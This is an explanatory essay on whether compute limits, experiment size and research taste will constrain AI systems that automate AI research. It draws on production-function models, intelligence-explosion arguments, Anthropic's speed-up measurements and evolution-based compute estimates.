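Neglected or unfamiliar combinations can be worth trying even if they are worse on average. The management scholar Lee Fleming found in 2001 that inventions from unfamiliar combinations were less useful on average but varied more in usefulness. Suppose familiar combinations have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while unfamiliar ones average −1 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The best of ten familiar combinations is 1.5 on average, compared with 1.3 for the best of ten unfamiliar ones. With a thousand of each, the best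 familiar combination averages 3.2 and the best unfamiliar one averages 3.9. A searcher who can run many trials should therefore take more risks than one who can run only a few.

Competition may discourage firms from taking those risks. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms choose how distant the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger advances, and AI improves their odds the most. A successful firm earns profits until a rival replaces its innovation. AI also helps rivals do this faster, and a distant innovation gives them more new ideas to build on.

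For example, suppose a firm discounts future income by 5 per cent a year. A nearby innovation earns $1 million a year for ten years on average, and a distant one earns $2 million a year for a little over four years on average. The nearby innovation is worth $6.7 million and the distant one $6.9 million. If AI lets rivals replace both five times as fast, their values fall to $1.8 million and $1.6 million, so the nearby innovation becomes the better choice.

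In the researchers' main simulation, firms choose more distant combinations as AI takes on more research tasks, until it does about 80 per cent of them. After that, firms choose closer ones. With other parameter values, the turning point comes at about 25 per cent, and the growth of knowledge begins to slow once AI does about 70 per cent. These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because the researchers didn't estimate the model from data. The reversal depends on the assumption that distant innovations help rivals more than close ones do. Without that assumption, more automation always leads firms to choose more distant combinations.

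Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion in two models published in 2025. In these models, moderately capable AI encourages small advances by making familiar work cheaper, and scientists turn to more novel research only once AI is capable enough.

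## What search limits imply for the pace of AI progress

AI research is a search over *training recipes*, which specify a model's design, its training data and the settings of each training step. To test a new recipe, researchers usually train a model with it and check whether that model beats one trained with the old recipe. Language models can now write the code for this test in minutes, but the training run still needs a great deal of compute. The effect of automated researchers on progress therefore depends on how far more thought can make up for a limited number of runs.

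### Training runs as trials

AI companies use far more compute on experiments than on training the models they release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments.

These experiments raise *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Estimates of its growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training in small models, to tenfold a year for the whole process. If efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes 900 units of compute to train today would take 300 after one year and 100 after two.

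Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for ten full-size runs. It could use half on five of these and the other half on 5,000 runs a thousandth of the size. If automated researchers propose a million ideas instead of 5,000, the laboratory still can't test more of them. It gains only if the researchers pick better ideas or learn more from each run.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

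Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a production function for AI research. The quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ.

K is the compute available for research, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how existing progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Research effort F combines compute and labour:

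F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute. The dispute is about σ, the *elasticity of substitution*. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of either input holds back the other. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).)

The table shows research effort when labour grows and compute stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1, and γ is one half.

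| Increase in labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 35 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000-fold | 330 | 32 | 2.0 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The first version of their analysis gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute, so compute and employees are good substitutes.

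The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models. These experiments became more expensive as models grew. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the theory doesn't allow negative values. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also increases.

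Both estimates use the same 27 observations, one per company per year, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs that year. The two sources may define the categories differently, but nobody has shown that the ratio stayed constant.

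### The argument for a software-driven acceleration

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI progress could speed up enormously without any more chips. Once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would then find even better algorithms.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, such a loop keeps accelerating under one of three conditions, depending on σ:

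- if σ is above 1, φ + λ must be greater than 1
- if σ equals 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must be greater than 1
- if σ is below 1, φ alone must be greater than 1.

With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.75 and γ = 0.5, each doubling of algorithm quality eventually takes 16 per cent less time than the one before if σ is above 1. If the first doubling takes a year, quality becomes infinite in the model after 6.3 years, so the model must stop being accurate before then. If σ equals 1, each doubling takes 9 per cent longer than the last, and if σ is below 1, it eventually takes 41 per cent longer. The third condition, which requires φ above 1, is very demanding because it implies that a fixed human staff would already produce ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

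Eth and Davidson think that the returns to AI research may be high enough for the loop to overcome diminishing returns. They acknowledge that training a model takes months and that experiments take a lot of compute, but answer that better algorithms reduce both the time and the compute needed. If efficiency doubles, a run that reaches a given capability takes half the compute, so a laboratory can do twice as many runs with the same hardware.

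But the best models improve at the same time. If researchers have to test ideas at the size of the best current model, the number of tests they can run is research compute divided by the compute for one such model. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't change this ratio. The disagreement is therefore largely about how small an informative experiment can be. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many. But a one-time gain doesn't remove the limit, and to do that they would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

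Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model how far such an explosion could go. Their result depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research, the losses from working in parallel, and how far algorithms are from their limits. Nobody has measured these parameters well, so they rely on judgment. They guess there is about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

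*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways that AI progress helps research. Progress increases the AI work done per unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Research tasks are complements in the model, so getting more AI work from the same compute helps less and less while some tasks still need people. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether those shortages would stop AI from speeding up its own improvement.

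### Gains that appear only in large models

Past improvements offer some evidence on whether small experiments are enough. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by adding and removing the main innovations in small models. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

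The proposed explanation is that the most important changes help large models more. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, began replacing an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. The extrapolated gain at the scale of the largest models of 2017 is 77-fold.

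In their reconstruction, all the changes together made training 3,360 times more efficient at the scale of 2023. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Measured in logarithms, as is usual for gains that multiply, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

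Experiments on small models can rank ideas in the wrong order for large ones. Suppose one change doubles efficiency at every size, while another improves it by 20 per cent in small models and tenfold in large ones. A laboratory that tests 5,000 ideas on small models and tries only the best few at full size may miss the second change. Testing each idea at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend would help, but this takes more compute per idea, and the trend may not continue.

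Gundlach and colleagues had to rely on such trends too. Their Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while the largest models of 2023 had many thousands of times more. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past gains also favoured large models because compute was growing quickly, which gave researchers little reason to look for methods that would work without more of it. If chips became scarce, researchers might find more methods that work at small scale. Scale therefore mattered in the search that researchers actually made, but a search under a fixed compute budget might go differently.

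### A fiftyfold speed-up and a missing twofold one

Measurements of AI's contribution differ greatly depending on whether they cover one task or the whole research effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude changes the code, runs it, times it and tries again, so each trial uses few resources and gives an exact score. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

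All these figures come from Anthropic, which warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that the speed-up doesn't apply to real training runs. Comparing models on the same task is more informative and shows very fast improvement at one kind of search.

The figures for the whole company are much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published that September, says that, by the company's own measurements, AI has not yet doubled the speed of its development work for any sustained period. It also says that the model is far from able to replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. This is self-reported as well, although a company that sells AI has little commercial reason to understate what it can do. (It may have a regulatory one.)

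METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, separately tested Opus 5.5 over ten working days. It examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic says outside testing supported its conclusion. METR wasn't paid for the work, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication.

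In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which falls between the twofold and fiftyfold figures. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The number of lines of code each engineer added per day had risen eightfold since 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

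A fourfold increase in each person's output is compatible with less than a twofold acceleration of research. In the production function with γ at one half, multiplying labour by four while compute stays fixed raises research effort 2.3-fold if σ is 2.58, twofold if it is 1, and 1.6-fold if it is 0.5. Duplicated work would reduce the effect on progress further. The absence of a twofold acceleration is therefore consistent with experiments being a bottleneck, but it could also mean, more simply, that staff overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic has already found that code review is a bottleneck separate from compute, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an instance of Amdahl's law.

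### Research taste as a prior

Researchers call the ability to tell in advance which experiments are worth running *taste*. In search terms, taste is a prior over experiments. Suppose one idea in twenty works at full size, and a laboratory has enough compute for 20 full-size runs a year. If it picks ideas at random, it can expect one success a year. If its researchers pick ideas that work 20 per cent of the time, it can expect four, which would take four times the compute with random picks.

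Open-ended research tests the ability to decide what to try more directly than a speed contest does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress towards answering either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own. But the agents failed at deciding what to try, which the training-code test leaves out.

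Anthropic has tried to measure taste. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher went in a wrong direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

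The human's choice in these cases was known to be poor, so a model could often win just by suggesting something different. At 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models won about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second, it would make the better choice 42 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still some evidence that models are acquiring taste, since the test cases were the same. But the test covers small decisions within a project, not the choice of project.

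In another Anthropic experiment, agents designed all the experiments themselves to study how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method that scored so well on this small test didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

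Anthropic argues that taste may matter less than critics think, because most AI progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction is evidence against this, since one design change produced most of the gain up to 2023. But their study covers only the first stage of training. Later stages, in which researchers build many separate tasks and reward signals, may depend more on the steady work that models already do well.

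### Evolution as a yardstick for blind search

Evolution, a search without any taste, produced human intelligence. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used this to estimate how much compute would be enough to produce a similarly capable AI by brute force. She took a rough figure of about 10²⁵ operations per second for all the nervous systems alive at one time and multiplied it by the roughly one billion years since nervous systems appeared, which gives a total on the order of 10⁴¹ operations.

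A computer that performs 10²¹ operations a second would need about three trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations. If training runs started at 10²⁷ operations and grew 4.5-fold a year, close to the trend since 2010, they would reach 10⁴¹ in about 21 years, but power and money would probably run out long before then. Cotra gave the estimate only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast, because researchers can do much better than evolution. Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence, and each organism provides it with little information beyond the number of offspring it leaves, whereas a language model in training receives a correction for every token it predicts.

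The estimate based on evolution could also be too low. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that observers exist only on planets where evolution produced intelligence. If intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in a million, observers on that planet still see a single search that worked, and they can't infer from their own existence how lucky it was. A programmer who repeated the search would then need about a million attempts on average, or 10⁴⁷ operations in total.

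Octopuses and crows provide evidence that avoids this problem, because they evolved their problem-solving abilities separately from our ancestors, and humans could have existed without them. Their abilities suggest that evolution can take at least some of the steps towards intelligence without extraordinary luck, but not that the last steps are easy.

The same selection effect makes it hard to judge the difficulty of AI research from its history. People found the Transformer, a large improvement, but we don't know how many equally good ideas they missed, or how long they would have taken to find it if the successful team had tried something else. Researchers also start from models that already work, so they don't have to repeat evolution's search. For both reasons, 10⁴¹ operations is a poor forecast of the compute they still need.

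### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. From past models, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that efficiency has grown in proportion to research effort, because both roughly tripled each year.

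Each doubling of efficiency will therefore come sooner than the last only if the 4.5 extra points more than double research effort, which requires each point to raise it by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was hard to distinguish from zero. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, too little to keep progress accelerating.

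This conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues include an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. That rate would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. But if AI has made researchers only twice as productive, each point has added about 4 per cent, which is below the threshold at either growth rate. The calculation also treats a researcher's productivity as total research effort, although compute is a large part of that effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest one.

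A self-improvement loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. AI may therefore exhaust the improvements that are easy to test, while those that are hard to test continue at their old pace. It might also become much better at mathematics, coding and its own training without improving as much at work that is hard to score.

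### The best case for each reading

The case for rapid progress is strongest if researchers and compute can substitute for each other at least moderately well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. No company could expand its human staff at that rate. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort 32-fold, even with no new chips. New chips will add to this, since the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Better models also earn more money, which pays for more experiments, so progress could speed up even if software improvements alone can't sustain the feedback loop.

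Recent models give this reading some support. Anthropic says that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which puts it on the higher trend line that began with Mythos. The higher line doesn't show that AI research caused the jump, because larger models and more compute could also have caused it.

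The slow reading is strongest if important ideas need large tests. Experiments already take most of the research compute, and the largest past gain grew with scale. Agents that could do all the engineering still failed to answer research questions. If σ is 0.5, extra labour can at most double research effort, and any sustained increase has to come from more compute. Shortages of power, capital and data could slow that increase, and so could politics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. This reading doesn't imply that AI progress will be slow in the ordinary sense. Even at the old pace, a threefold gain in efficiency every year cuts the compute needed to train a model of the same capability by a factor of 243 in five years.

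Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could settle part of the dispute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers. With γ at one half, doubling labour raises research effort by 47 per cent if σ is 2.58 and by 33 per cent if it is 0.5, a difference too small to detect from a manager's guess. Multiplying labour by a hundred raises research effort 35-fold in the first case and less than twofold in the second. A laboratory could run this larger test by giving one team a hundred times as many AI agents as another, but the same compute for experiments.
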